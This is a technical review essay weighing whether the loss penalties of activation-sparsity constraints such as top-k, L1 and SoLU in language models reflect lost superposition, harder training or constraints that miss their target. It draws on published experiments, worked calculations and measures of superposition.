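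*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes the densest latents in layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The two densest were the same in every autoencoder examined. One was active on about 40% of tokens and activated more strongly later in the context, while the other was active on about 35% and activated more strongly earlier. A latent for the first position was active on about 30% of tokens, and one for repetition on about 20%. The weaker values of the two densest latents seemed to be missing, probably because the autoencoder's top-k rule had removed them. A top-k rule on an MLP layer could damage graded signals in the same way, by removing their weaker values.

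The experiments in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) are good evidence that dense latents reflect activity in the language model rather than how autoencoders train. The researchers called a latent dense if it was active on more than 10% of tokens. They trained an autoencoder on the residual stream at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new autoencoder on the rest. The new autoencoder had far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, the dense latents appeared again. The result held for autoencoders with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

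The team could also interpret some of the latents. Some track the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or context. In early layers, some separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from other words. In middle layers, some appear to track the current topic. About a fifth of the dense latents at layer 25 (21 of them) raise or lower the probability of tokens that start with a particular letter. Another 40% lie partly in directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts. Removing one pair of these made the model's predictions more confident, so at least some dense signals affect the output.

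However, Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy sums of sparse features. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens also come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Each pair covers the positive and negative sides of one quantity, so there are fewer dense signals than dense latents. The number of dense latents rises in the last two layers of Gemma 2 2B. This fits Takahashi and colleagues' decision to leave their last two layers dense, although they worked with different models.

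### What a generous limit should cost

Someone who favours superposition can reply that most features of language are rare. *Toy Models of Superposition* gives its own authors as an example, since language models have information about several of them even though their names presumably appear far less than once in a million tokens. Without superposition, and with one neuron per feature, the number of active neurons equals the number of active features. A k comfortably above that number should add almost nothing to the loss, as in the layer with 100 features when they are rarer.

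| Probability that each feature is on | Average number on | Expected squared error under top-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | practically 0 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 20 |

If a model with such a generous limit still had a loss penalty, superposition could explain it, because a rare feature spread over 20 neurons uses 20 of the k neurons allowed to be active. Deleting features that have their own neurons could not explain the penalty. Lost expressivity is therefore most plausible when common features matter, but networks have the least reason to put those features in superposition.

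It is hard to know which values of k are generous. Ordinary models already leave most neurons inactive. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that about 82% of activations were zero in a squared-ReLU model with 162 million parameters, and about 93% in Nemotron-H-8B, a squared-ReLU model with eight billion. Keeping 10% of activations would therefore discard little from the larger model on an average token. But experimenters often choose much tighter limits. In the wider models of Takahashi and colleagues, k = 64 keeps about 3% of 2,048 entries, and *Sparse Transformer* includes models with k = 8. The number of active neurons in a dense model also doesn't determine how many features are active, because a few spread-out features can activate many neurons.

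Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, deleted weak activations from trained models without retraining them, and looked for the largest share they could delete while keeping 99% of a model's accuracy. Among the MLP activations they tested, they could delete the largest share from the inputs to W_out. For LLaDA-8B, which generates text by filling in masked tokens over several steps, that share averaged 68% and ranged from 51% to 83% depending on the task. The share was lower for ordinary left-to-right models of similar size.

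These results support the reply for limits that keep at least a third of the neurons, but not for limits that keep only 3%. Accuracy can also hold steady while loss rises, and the remaining activations may still contain superposition. Szatkowski and colleagues found that larger models tended to tolerate more deletion, whereas SoLU on its own harmed larger models more. This is weak evidence against lost expressivity as the explanation for SoLU's penalty, though SoLU also suppresses activations more strongly in wider layers.

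A test on a vision model also gives the reply some support. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports using transcoders to replace all 12 MLP layers of a CLIP model, which matches images with text. A transcoder is a sparse network that learns to imitate a layer's output from its input. On images of icons, accuracy fell only from 74.3% to 72.9%. But transcoders usually have many more units than the layers they imitate, so one would also expect good performance with few active units if the original layers had used superposition.

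The reply also depends on common features leaving most of the k places free. The numbers for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B allow a rough check. If 21 dense latents are a fifth of all the dense latents, there are about 105 in an autoencoder with more than 15,000 latents. Each is active on more than 10% of tokens, so more than ten of them are active on an average token, and perhaps several times that. For the four dense latents in GPT-2 small, the average is little more than one. Ten dense signals would exceed a limit of k = 8. At k = 64 they would leave most places free if each took only one neuron, but the approximation of x² used ten neurons for a single variable.

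These counts come from the residual stream, and the number of MLP neurons that carry dense signals could be lower or higher. It could be lower because a signal can travel along the residual stream without activating any neuron in the layers it passes. Some MLP neurons carry dense signals, however, and Sun and colleagues compare their position latents to "position neurons" that earlier researchers found in GPT-2 models. The number could be higher because autoencoders may undercount dense signals, which their training discourages. On present evidence, lost expressivity could explain a large part of the penalty when k is around 8. At k = 64 or more, that would require dense signals to occupy many more MLP neurons than we would expect from these counts.

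## The view that the penalty reflects harder training

A constrained model may predict text poorly because training failed to find much better weights that satisfy the same constraint. The penalty would then be mostly an optimisation gap, and it would be poor evidence about superposition. Elhage and colleagues first suspected something similar for SoLU, and added the LayerNorm to correct the scale of the activations. They later credited superposition with at least part of the resulting improvement, so their original explanation may still account for some of it.

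Untuned hyperparameters may account for some of the 30–50% reduction in effective model size from SoLU alone. They matter less for SoLU with a LayerNorm, which matched the baseline without tuning.

### How much SoLU shrinks a layer's output

Suppose the inputs to a layer's neurons follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 at the start of training. Common settings come close to this. For example, if the weights start with a standard deviation of 0.02 and each neuron reads 2,048 normalised values, its input has a standard deviation of 0.9.

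In a wide layer of n neurons, the softmax total is close to n times the average of exp(x), which is e^(1/2), or about 1.65. The average of (x exp(x))² is 5e², or about 36.9. The root-mean-square size of SoLU's outputs (the square root of their average square) is therefore about

√(5e²) / (n e^(1/2)) = 3.69 / n

For GeLU, the same quantity is 0.65 at any width.

| Neurons in the layer | SoLU output size | GeLU output size | Ratio |
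|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.0018 | 0.65 | 360 |
| 8,192 | 0.00045 | 0.65 | 1,450 |
| 32,768 | 0.00011 | 0.65 | 5,800 |

An untrained SoLU layer with 8,192 neurons adds almost nothing to the residual stream, and the gradients that pass back through its activation function are about 1,000 times smaller than under GeLU. Both effects would occur whether or not the trained model used superposition, because activity in an untrained layer is spread over all the neurons, and SoLU shrinks activity that is spread out.

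The effect on training depends on the optimiser. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, so the weights in W_out would move about 1,450 times more slowly, and a move of the same size would have 1,450 times less effect on the output. Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. The weights would then move at their usual speed, but each move would still have less effect on the output.

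The network could compensate by enlarging W_out, but this would be slow. With the settings in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, for example, Adam moves a weight by about 0.001 per step at most, and weights start at around 0.02. Enlarging them 1,450-fold, to 29, would take about 29,000 steps in one direction, roughly the whole training run of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero, would stop their growth at about 10.

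Enlarging W_in is much easier. If its entries grow about fourfold, ten or so neurons will take most of the softmax total on a typical token, and their outputs will no longer be tiny. In the extreme case, a neuron with an input of 15 has an output of almost 15 when the other 8,191 inputs are zero. The layer's activation vector then has a length of about 15, compared with about 59 for an untrained GeLU layer. SoLU's designers wanted activity to concentrate in this way. A SoLU model can therefore overcome the scale problem, but the calculation does not show how much training time this takes or how good the resulting solution is. Training SoLU with a constant multiplier in place of the LayerNorm would help answer this.

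Because the shrinkage is proportional to width, scale could also explain why SoLU alone harmed larger models more, if all the neurons in a layer share one softmax. In their larger models, however, Elhage and colleagues divided each layer's neurons into blocks with separate softmaxes, so the shrinkage depended on block size instead. With eight blocks of 1,024 neurons, the outputs would have a size of 0.0036 instead of 0.00045. If the preliminary SoLU-only models used blocks of a fixed size, wider layers would have shrunk their outputs no more than narrow ones, and scale would not explain the trend. The team found informally that blocking had little effect on performance, but each block also had its own LayerNorm, which would have hidden any effect of scale.

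### Settings chosen for dense models

Research on models with sparse weights shows how much harm unsuitable training settings can do. In *Sparse maximal update parameterization*, Dey, Bergsma and Hestness (2024) trained GPT-like language models in which a random, fixed share of the weights stayed at zero. Each neuron then adds up fewer terms, so its values shrink. With 99.2% of the weights at zero, these values start out about 11 times smaller than in a dense model. They found that the best learning rate and the best initial weights changed with sparsity, although most researchers reuse the settings of dense models.

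Dey and colleagues enlarged the initial weights and the learning rate according to the share of weights that remained. At 99.2% sparsity, this gave a loss 11.9% lower than standard settings did, and 1.9% lower than an earlier method that corrects for a model's width but not its sparsity. On a loss of 3 nats, even 1.9% is nearly 0.06 nats, which is within the range implied by the reported reduction for SoLU alone. They warn that poor settings can make a comparison inconclusive or even reverse its result. In image classification, *Learning Activation Functions for Sparse Neural Networks* (2023) reports a 7.17% reduction in accuracy when a network with sparse weights kept the hyperparameters used for the dense network.

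These studies removed weights, and a limit on active neurons might require less adjustment of the training settings. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* kept the baseline's settings for its L1 models because the penalty did not seem to affect which settings worked best. Top-k also leaves the surviving activations at full size, so it does not shrink activations as much as SoLU does. But both L1 and top-k can stop individual neurons from learning.

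### Neurons that stop learning

Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change in that weight would alter the loss. When a neuron is outside the top k on a token, its output stays at zero, so a tiny change in its incoming or outgoing weights doesn't affect the loss. Those weights therefore receive no gradient from that token.

With the smallest limit in *Sparse Transformer*, k = 8, the average neuron has few tokens to learn from. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, so it is active on one token in 1,024, or 16 tokens in each training batch of 16,384. In an untrained ReLU layer without the limit, it would be active on about half the tokens. A neuron that represents a rare feature may need only a few examples, as long as it is active when the feature appears. But if the neuron best suited to a feature starts just outside the top k, it gets no gradient that would bring it in.

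A neuron that is outside the top k on every input stops learning. It can recover only if other parts of the network change, and meanwhile weight decay keeps shrinking its weights. Under ReLU, a neuron dies in a similar way if its input is negative on every token. An L1 penalty makes this more likely because it pushes activations toward zero and has no further effect on them once they reach it.

Top-k also makes a layer's output jump. Suppose neurons a and b have activations of 1.00 and 0.99, and only one place is left among the top k. A tiny change that puts b ahead removes a's contribution to the output and adds b's, which may point in a different direction. The gradient is computed with the selection held fixed, so it doesn't include the effect of this swap. ReLU on its own does not cause such jumps, because a neuron's output is zero at the point where it switches on or off.

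Researchers can avoid some of these problems by calculating gradients differently. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) applies top-k to adapters, small sets of weights added to a trained model. The adapter computes its output with ordinary top-k selection, but training uses the gradient of a softmax-based approximation, so every unit receives some gradient, including those outside the top k.

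### Changing the training recipe

The best evidence that a different training recipe can recover most of a loss penalty comes from *Stochastic activations* (Lomeli, Douze and colleagues, 2025), which compares ReLU with SiLU. SiLU is x times sigmoid(x) and, unlike ReLU, lets gradients through when x is negative. A model with three billion parameters reached a validation loss of 1.974 with SiLU and 2.043 with ReLU, a penalty of 0.069 nats.

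The team then trained a model that, for negative inputs, used SiLU with probability 0.3 and ReLU otherwise. It used only ReLU for the last 5% of training steps, so the finished model was an ordinary ReLU network. Even so, its loss was 1.992, and the penalty fell to 0.018. In a model half the size, the same method reduced the penalty from 0.039 to 0.016.

The finished network was also a possible result of ordinary ReLU training, so that training fell at least 0.051 nats short of the best attainable loss. A better recipe might have improved the SiLU model too, so this figure is not quite a measurement of the optimisation gap. ReLU is also a mild constraint, and nobody adopts it to remove superposition. But attributing the whole original penalty of 0.069 nats to what a ReLU network cannot compute would have overestimated the effect of that limitation almost fourfold, even without allowing for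 further improvements.

The evidence for L1 points the other way. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model from *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, an L1 penalty killed more than 30% of the neurons, most of them within the first 1,000 or so steps. The researchers counted a neuron as dead if it was never active during a training step of about a million tokens. One remedy they tried was mixing a little random noise into dead neurons' incoming weights after every step. The other was training for 5,000 steps without the L1 penalty, then phasing it in over the next 5,000 to a weight 15 times as large as before.

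| Training recipe | Active neurons per layer | Loss | Loss penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No L1 penalty | 911 | 2.255 | none |
| L1 from the start | 29 | 2.297 | 0.042 |
| L1 from the start, with noise for dead neurons | 29 | 2.298 | 0.043 |
| L1 phased in | 108 | 2.293 | 0.038 |

Both remedies prevented almost all the neuron deaths, but neither lowered the loss much. Phasing in the L1 penalty gave the lowest loss of the three sparse models, but with nearly four times as many active neurons, so even this small gain may come from weaker sparsity. Adding noise is the more informative test because it kept the number of active neurons the same, and it recovered none of the loss penalty. The dead neurons had accounted for roughly a fifth of the model's parameters. By the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, removing that many parameters would raise the loss by about 0.035 nats, so one might have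 expected the noise to recover most of the loss penalty.

Dead neurons therefore probably do not explain this penalty, but the result does not rule out other training problems. A revived neuron can be active now and then without having learned anything useful, and all three sparse models used the dense model's learning rate.

Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, also eliminated dead units without removing the disadvantage. Each MLP layer in their ParityTransformer follows a sparse layer that selects a few features from a very large fixed set of directions. In early experiments, as many as 90% of the features died during training. The team eliminated the dead features by standardising each feature's score by its own running mean and standard deviation, so that a feature with generally low scores could still be selected.

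Even so, the ParityTransformers needed 20 billion tokens to reach roughly the loss that dense models reached with 2 to 3 billion. At 205 million parameters they needed 9.4 times as many tokens, and at 1.3 billion they needed 6.7 times as many. Mack and colleagues conclude that the sparse layer puts no obvious limit on what the model can do. But a model could need more tokens to match a briefly trained baseline either because it learns more slowly or because the lowest loss it can reach is higher. Training both models for much longer would help distinguish these explanations by showing whether the gap closes.

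*ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) reports very similar performance for ReLU, GELU and SiLU in a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. Its claim that ReLU can make up any small deficit with slightly longer training has the same ambiguity, because GELU and SiLU would presumably also benefit from the extra steps.

### Remedies without a clean comparison

For top-k, the published results do not show how much of the penalty comes from harder training. *Sparse Transformer* reinitialised inactive neurons every 1,000 steps in all its models, so there is no model without this step for comparison. Even so, at k = 8, 3.5% of neurons were dead in layers of 8,192 and 22.9% in layers of 16,384, so doubling the width added only about 60% more working neurons. Better training might therefore lower the loss of a wide top-k model.

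Takahashi and colleagues introduced top-k gradually. They multiplied the activations outside the top k by a factor α that fell from 1 to 0 over the first 20% of training, so these activations could still contribute and receive gradients early on. They report that this greatly improved convergence, but all the top-k models in their published comparisons use the gradual schedule, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

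In an eight-layer model, the dense baseline had a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 14.67, compared with 19.40 when every layer used top-k, a penalty of 0.28 nats. Leaving the last layer dense reduced the penalty to 0.15 nats, and leaving the last two dense reduced it to 0.09.

This recovers about two-thirds of the penalty, but it lifts the constraint from a quarter of the layers, which could narrow either gap. The large effect of the last layer may well reflect lost expressivity, because when that layer uses top-k, 64 active values have to determine the probabilities of 32,000 possible tokens. The constraint also applies to the hidden states of whole transformer layers, so the numbers may not hold for MLP neurons.

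### Knowing when tuning is good enough

Those who attribute the penalty to superposition or lost expressivity can reply that harder training does not explain a penalty that remains after good tuning. This is true if "good" means that both models come equally close to their best attainable losses, but it is difficult to know when they have.

The loss reached in a training run is only an upper bound on the best attainable loss. If a change to the training recipe lowers the constrained model's loss without loosening the constraint, this proves that earlier training fell short and is evidence of an optimisation gap. Failing to find such a change does not establish an expressivity gap, because an untried one might still work.

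Researchers can still make it more plausible that the penalty comes from the sparsity constraint itself, not from harder training. The case is stronger if the best learning rate lies well inside the range they tried, if unrelated remedies for training problems lead to about the same loss, and if the penalty stays the same as both models train for longer. The dense baseline needs as much tuning as the constrained model, or the comparison will favor the constrained model. Starting the constrained model from the weights of a trained dense one would also test whether it had been stuck with a poor solution.

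By these standards, there is some evidence that the L1 penalty of about 0.04 nats is an expressivity gap, since preventing neuron deaths barely changed it. But the three sparse runs shared an optimiser, a learning rate and a training length, so they were not a broad search. Another reason for caution is that the original transformer used ReLU in 2017, yet in 2025 Lomeli and colleagues could still lower ReLU's loss by 0.05 nats with a new recipe.

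SoLU on its own has had far less attention. Until someone corrects its scale and tunes it, harder training is at least as good an explanation for its penalty as the loss of superposition.

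## The view that the constraint misses its target

Even a loss penalty that remains after careful tuning is evidence about superposition only if the constraint removed superposition, or at least much of it. A limit on active neurons doesn't guarantee this, because features can share neurons even when only two are active at a time. When only one is active, features cannot be in superposition, but that neuron may still respond to several unrelated features, so inspecting neurons is a poor way to tell whether the constraint removed superposition.

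### How much room a few active neurons leave

Suppose a layer has 512 neurons and a top-2 rule. There are 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 possible pairs of active neurons, and the layer could use each pair to encode a different feature. A feature can be read by adding the activations of its two neurons. If active neurons have an activation of 1, the sum is 2 for the feature that is on, 1 for the 1,020 features that share one neuron with it, and 0 for all the others, so a threshold between 1 and 2 always identifies the right feature. The layer obeys the top-2 rule on every token while representing about 255 times as many features as it has neurons.

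This code can handle only one feature at a time, but a looser limit on active neurons allows several. The main model in *Sparse Transformer* keeps 8 of 8,192 neurons active in each layer. Suppose such a layer represented 81,920 features, ten times its number of neurons, and assigned each feature a random pair of neurons. With four features on, the eight active neurons form 28 pairs, of which 24 belong to none of the four. Each of those 24 has about a 0.24% chance of being the code for some other feature, so about 6% of tokens would produce a false reading. The limit of eight active neurons therefore allows a code like this, though training may never find one.

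With one active neuron per token, the activation vector always lies along a neuron axis. Two features that use the same neuron therefore have the same direction, and later layers cannot distinguish them unless different activation strengths represent different features. Shi and colleagues count features as being in superposition only if their directions overlap and a decoder can still recover each one. Features merged on a single neuron fail the second condition, so superposition is impossible with a limit of one active neuron and only harder with a limit of two or more.

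### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

After several attempts to encourage activation sparsity, Bricken and colleagues tried the strictest limit and trained models with one-hot activations, where only one neuron is active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but individual neurons were still polysemantic. They concluded that changes to the architecture could not produce fully monosemantic language models. Their account is short and gives no measurements, but they explain the result with a small calculation.

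Suppose a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and there are four features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one feature is present on each token, all four are equally common, and each determines a different next token. The model can learn one prediction for each state of the neuron. If the neuron responds only to A, the model can predict the next token with certainty whenever A is present. The rest of the time, it spreads its probability over three tokens, at a loss of ln 3. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always spreads its probability over two tokens.

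| Features that activate the neuron | Cross-entropy loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | ln 4 = 1.39 | 0.75 |
| A | 0.75 × ln 3 = 0.82 | 0.5 |
| A and B | ln 2 = 0.69 | 0.5 |

The polysemantic neuron gives the lower cross-entropy loss, even though the model cannot distinguish A from B. The two arrangements have the same squared error on these predictions, as the last column shows. This agrees with the team's remark that models trained on squared error need not have the problem, but language models train on cross-entropy.

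Sharing has a larger advantage when there are many features. With 512 one-hot neurons and 5,120 equally common features, the loss is ln 10, or 2.3 nats, if each neuron represents ten features. The loss would be 7.6 nats if 511 neurons each represented one feature and the last represented the remaining 4,609.

Unequal frequencies can reverse the result. In this example, the neuron lowers the loss by the entropy of its on-off state, which is greatest when it is on half the time. If A is present on 70% of tokens and the other features on 10% each, a neuron for A alone gives a loss of 0.33 nats and a neuron for A and B gives 0.44. A common feature can therefore have a neuron of its own, while rarer features have to share.

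Neurons can also become polysemantic when there are enough of them for every feature. Lecomte and colleagues, in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity. Before training, the random weights may happen to connect two unrelated features most strongly to the same neuron, and training can then strengthen both connections. For example, a layer with 256 features and 4,096 neurons has 16 neurons for every feature. But it also has 32,640 pairs of features, each with a 1 in 4,096 chance of starting out on the same neuron, so about eight pairs will do so.

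The paper demonstrates the effect in toy models and lists regularisation and noise among its causes. Shi and colleagues point out that regularisation that encourages sparsity can preserve these accidental pairings. An L1 penalty added to separate features could therefore help keep some of them together. The effect should be strongest for features that rarely occur together, because they seldom interfere and training does little to move them apart.

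### What ratings of neurons can establish

If every neuron responded to exactly one feature on all inputs, there could be no more features than neurons, and superposition would be impossible. Perfect monosemanticity would therefore show that a constraint had worked. High neuron ratings fall well short of establishing perfect monosemanticity, because they are based on a sample of each neuron's activations and allow some exceptions. Low ratings are also inconclusive, because one-hot models have polysemantic neurons without superposition.

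A good automated score in *Sparse Transformer* can leave out a lot. For each of 100 randomly chosen neurons, a language model read the passages that activated the neuron most and wrote a description. It then used the description alone to sort 20 new examples, half of which activated the neuron and half of which left it inactive. The score is the share it sorted correctly, so guessing gives 0.5. The top-8 model scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for a dense model with about the same loss and 0.667 for a dense model of the same width.

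This is a large improvement. The paper also describes 20 neurons examined by hand, each of which responded to a recognisable concept, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story. But a score of 0.866 means about 2.7 errors in 20 examples. If all the errors were on active examples, the average neuron would have been active for some other reason on about a quarter of its active examples. The test also chose active examples in proportion to their activation strength, so it seldom included weak activations, where other features seemed to be hidden in SoLU models.

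A coherent set of top examples is weak evidence. In a 2021 study cited by Shi and colleagues, Bolukbasi and colleagues found coherent patterns among the top examples for random directions about as often as for trained neurons.

Scores can also overstate polysemanticity. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) tested standard polysemanticity scores on words with several meanings. For neurons that the scores flagged as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of activating inputs contained the same word form. Many of these neurons may respond consistently to a word's spelling and only appear to mix unrelated concepts. A constraint that made neurons less sensitive to spelling would improve the score without necessarily changing the number of features per neuron.

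### Sparse training with mixed results

Other attempts to make neurons specialise have had less effect than top-8. *Training for Interpretability*, an essay about experiments on a model with 30 million parameters, reports that a top-k rule that kept 10% of neurons reduced a measure of polysemanticity by about 30%. Of the 20 neurons inspected from each model, 45% looked monosemantic in the top-k model, compared with 25% in the baseline. The sample is small, but it suggests that a fairly strict limit can leave many neurons polysemantic.

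The essay also describes a more direct attempt to reduce superposition, by penalising correlations between neurons. Correlations fell by about 40%, but polysemanticity rose by about 15%. Two neurons can have uncorrelated activations even if each responds to an arbitrary mixture of concepts. Low correlations between neurons also don't show that feature directions have stopped overlapping.

In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer with winner-take-all gates, which kept between one and eight units active and blocked the others. The training loss was the sum of the losses with and without the blocking. They removed the gates after training, so the finished model was an ordinary transformer with no limit on its active neurons.

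By the paper's measure, an L1 norm, the finished models were less sparse (0.62 to 0.76) than the baseline (0.44). What this means for activation sparsity is unclear, because the introduction describes the norm as one of activations and the methods section describes it as one of weights. Either way, the norm measures total magnitude, not the number of active neurons. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a sparse training rule produces a sparse model.

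Several measures of interpretability still improved. In the one self-ablating model whose neurons the team rated, the average score for automated explanations rose from 0.41 to 0.46. The number of connections needed to explain how the models complete a simple grammatical task fell from 79 to between 30 and 70.

Perplexity rose from 5.73 to between 6.47 and 6.97, a loss penalty of 0.12 to 0.20 nats. The finished models could use superposition freely, so the penalty is hard to read as the effect of losing it. It may instead reflect how hard it is to find weights that work both with and without the gates. The models whose gates chose units for all layers together also had their largest penalty at k = 8 and their smallest at k = 1. If the penalty measured how much superposition the rule had removed, the strictest rule should have produced the largest penalty.

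### What could reconcile the findings

Bricken and colleagues' one-hot models had polysemantic neurons even though their limit was stricter than that of the top-8 model, whose neurons seem mostly monosemantic. The most obvious difference is the number of neurons available for each feature. The top-8 model has 8,192 neurons in each of its five layers and trained on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written in words small children understand. The main model in Bricken and colleagues' paper has only 512 MLP neurons in total and trained on the Pile, which is much more varied. One of its neurons responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

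If the one-hot models were of similar size and trained on similar data, each of their neurons had to represent far more features, and the four-feature calculation would fully apply. A very wide layer trained on simple stories may have enough neurons to give most of the useful features one each. Width alone is not enough, since the dense model with 8,192 neurons per layer scored only 0.667. The limit seems to matter most when the layer is also wide. The weaker effect in *Training for Interpretability* is consistent with this, because its top-k rule kept one neuron in ten, whereas top-8 keeps one in 1,024.

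The standard for calling a neuron polysemantic may also differ. A neuron that activates for "plan", "brainstorm" and "discuss" passes the automated test under the description "planning verbs", but someone who thought the model used these words differently could call the neuron polysemantic. Broad descriptions are probably more accurate on stories for small children, which contain fewer unusual contexts where a neuron might respond to something else.

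These explanations concern polysemanticity, and they don't settle whether the top-8 model is free of superposition. Its neurons look more like single features than those of the one-hot models, even though only the top-8 limit leaves room for superposition. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in trained models comes from superposition.

### What follows for the loss penalty

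A sparsity constraint can raise the loss through its side effects even if it leaves superposition in place, so a loss penalty does not show that superposition fell.

Inferring that the baseline had no superposition because there was no penalty is equally risky. SoLU with a LayerNorm had no penalty, perhaps because superposition had returned. A constrained model could also match the baseline by using more neurons. The top-8 model in *Sparse Transformer* has about the same loss as a dense model with one-eighth as many neurons.

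An experiment in the same paper shows how a narrower dense layer could do similar work. The researchers trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the top-8 layers, and it reproduced the output with an error of about 8% on a normalised scale. When a sparse neuron was active, about 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the dense layer's activity. Each dense neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons. The experiment shows that equal performance is compatible with very different amounts of sharing, though it does not show that a dense model trained on text would arrive at the same arrangement.

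The baseline may also have superposition that it doesn't need. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports that changing the initial bias made toy networks more monosemantic without increasing the loss, even when they had fewer neurons than features. Training can evidently reach equally good solutions that share neurons to different degrees. Finding no loss penalty would then suggest that superposition hadn't lowered the baseline's loss, but it wouldn't be evidence that superposition was absent.

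### Measuring superposition directly

When the feature directions are known, one can calculate how far each feature has a dimension to itself. Ivanov and colleagues use a formula from *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which W_i is the direction of feature i, with a length that reflects how strongly the layer represents it:

D_i = |W_i|⁴ / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²

D_i is 1 if the feature is perpendicular to all the others and smaller if it overlaps with them. For three features 120 degrees apart on two neurons, each pair has an inner product of −0.5, so D_i is 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two-thirds. The three values add up to 2, the number of neurons. Shi and colleagues propose a second measure, the packing degree, which is the largest number of overlapping features that a given kind of decoder can read back accurately, divided by the number of dimensions. A value above 1 means superposition. If a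 constraint prevented superposition, the constrained model's packing degree would be at most 1.

Neither measure applies directly to a language model, whose features are unknown. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate the number of features with a sparse autoencoder. They calculate each latent's share p_i of the total activation over many inputs, and from these shares an effective number of features:

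F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

Four latents with equal shares of the activation give F = 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives an estimate of superposition, and a result above 1 means the layer represents more effective features than it has neurons.

In 100 toy networks that compressed 20 features into five neurons, this estimate had a correlation of 0.94 with a reference value calculated from the networks' weights. Bereska and colleagues also applied it to networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Earlier research had found that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic, because networks store features redundantly across several neurons. In these networks, however, dropout reduced the effective number of features by up to half. Bereska and colleagues suggest that the redundant copies take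 up capacity, leaving room for fewer features. If so, polysemanticity can rise while superposition falls, which is another reason not to use one to measure the other.

This estimate has a serious weakness for testing a sparsity constraint, because it gives little weight to rarely active features, which are the most suited to superposition. In the paper's example, a network has 1,000 interpretable features but an F of only 50. If that network had 100 neurons, the estimate would be 0.5, suggesting no superposition, even though the network would have ten features per neuron.

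The result also depends on the autoencoder. With a weak L1 penalty, the count kept rising as the team enlarged the autoencoder, because larger autoencoders split single features into several latents. Stronger penalties made the count level off, but very strong ones suppressed real features. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing networks under identical autoencoder settings and not treating F as a literal count.

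Comparing a constrained model with its dense baseline using identical autoencoder settings is useful, but it may not be fair. In *Training for Interpretability*, autoencoders trained on the top-k models used fewer latents than those trained on the baseline, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately. A lower feature count could then mean that the constrained model had fewer features or that the autoencoder missed some of them.

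*Sparse Transformer* tests how well autoencoders find the right directions. The output of each top-8 layer is a sum of eight known vectors, so the researchers could compare those vectors with the ones an autoencoder learned. They gave the autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct number active at once, but the average cosine similarity between a true vector and the closest learned one was only 0.465, an angle of about 62 degrees. A transcoder reached 0.709, or about 45 degrees, which makes transcoders the better starting point, although they were also far from exact.

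Latents themselves can also mix features. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that when features often occur together, the need to reconstruct activations accurately while using few latents makes autoencoders polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* examined autoencoders for GPT-2 and found that 18% to 32% of the active latents in each layer failed to distinguish different senses of the same word. Quadrupling the size of the autoencoder barely changed this.

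Current methods could therefore offer some evidence that a constraint had reduced superposition, particularly if the difference was large and held across autoencoder sizes, L1 penalties and both types of sparse network. They cannot yet show that a constraint has eliminated it. Bereska and colleagues suggest using SoLU to limit superposition in future experiments, but they did not measure a SoLU model. The belief that SoLU reduced superposition still rests on its design and on ratings of neurons.

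## How large the penalty is, and whether more neurons remove it

Even without a direct measure of superposition, a loss penalty can limit how much superposition could have helped the dense baseline. If a constraint removed some superposition and otherwise did only harm, that superposition lowered the baseline's loss by no more than the whole penalty. This limit doesn't cover any superposition that survived. Two published penalties are fairly close on a common scale, though they appear very different as reported. SoLU alone made models perform like ones 30–50% smaller, whereas *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* describes the penalty for leaving only about one neuron in 200 active as negligible.

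### Strong sparsity at a small cost

The second result comes from training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with eight values of λ, the weight on the L1 penalty, ranging from zero to a value that left less than one neuron per layer active on an average token. The researchers recommend the value that left 29 of 5,632 neurons active and raised the loss by 0.042 nats, or 1.9%. Performance began to deteriorate when fewer than about 0.5% of neurons, or 28, were active, so the recommended value is close to that threshold.

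Average accuracy on seven sets of test questions hardly changed, and the same was true for models of other sizes.

| Parameters | Accuracy without L1 | Accuracy with L1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.4% | 40.4% |
| 1 billion | 44.6% | 44.7% |
| 1.5 billion | 46.4% | 46.2% |
| 2 billion | 49.1% | 48.8% |

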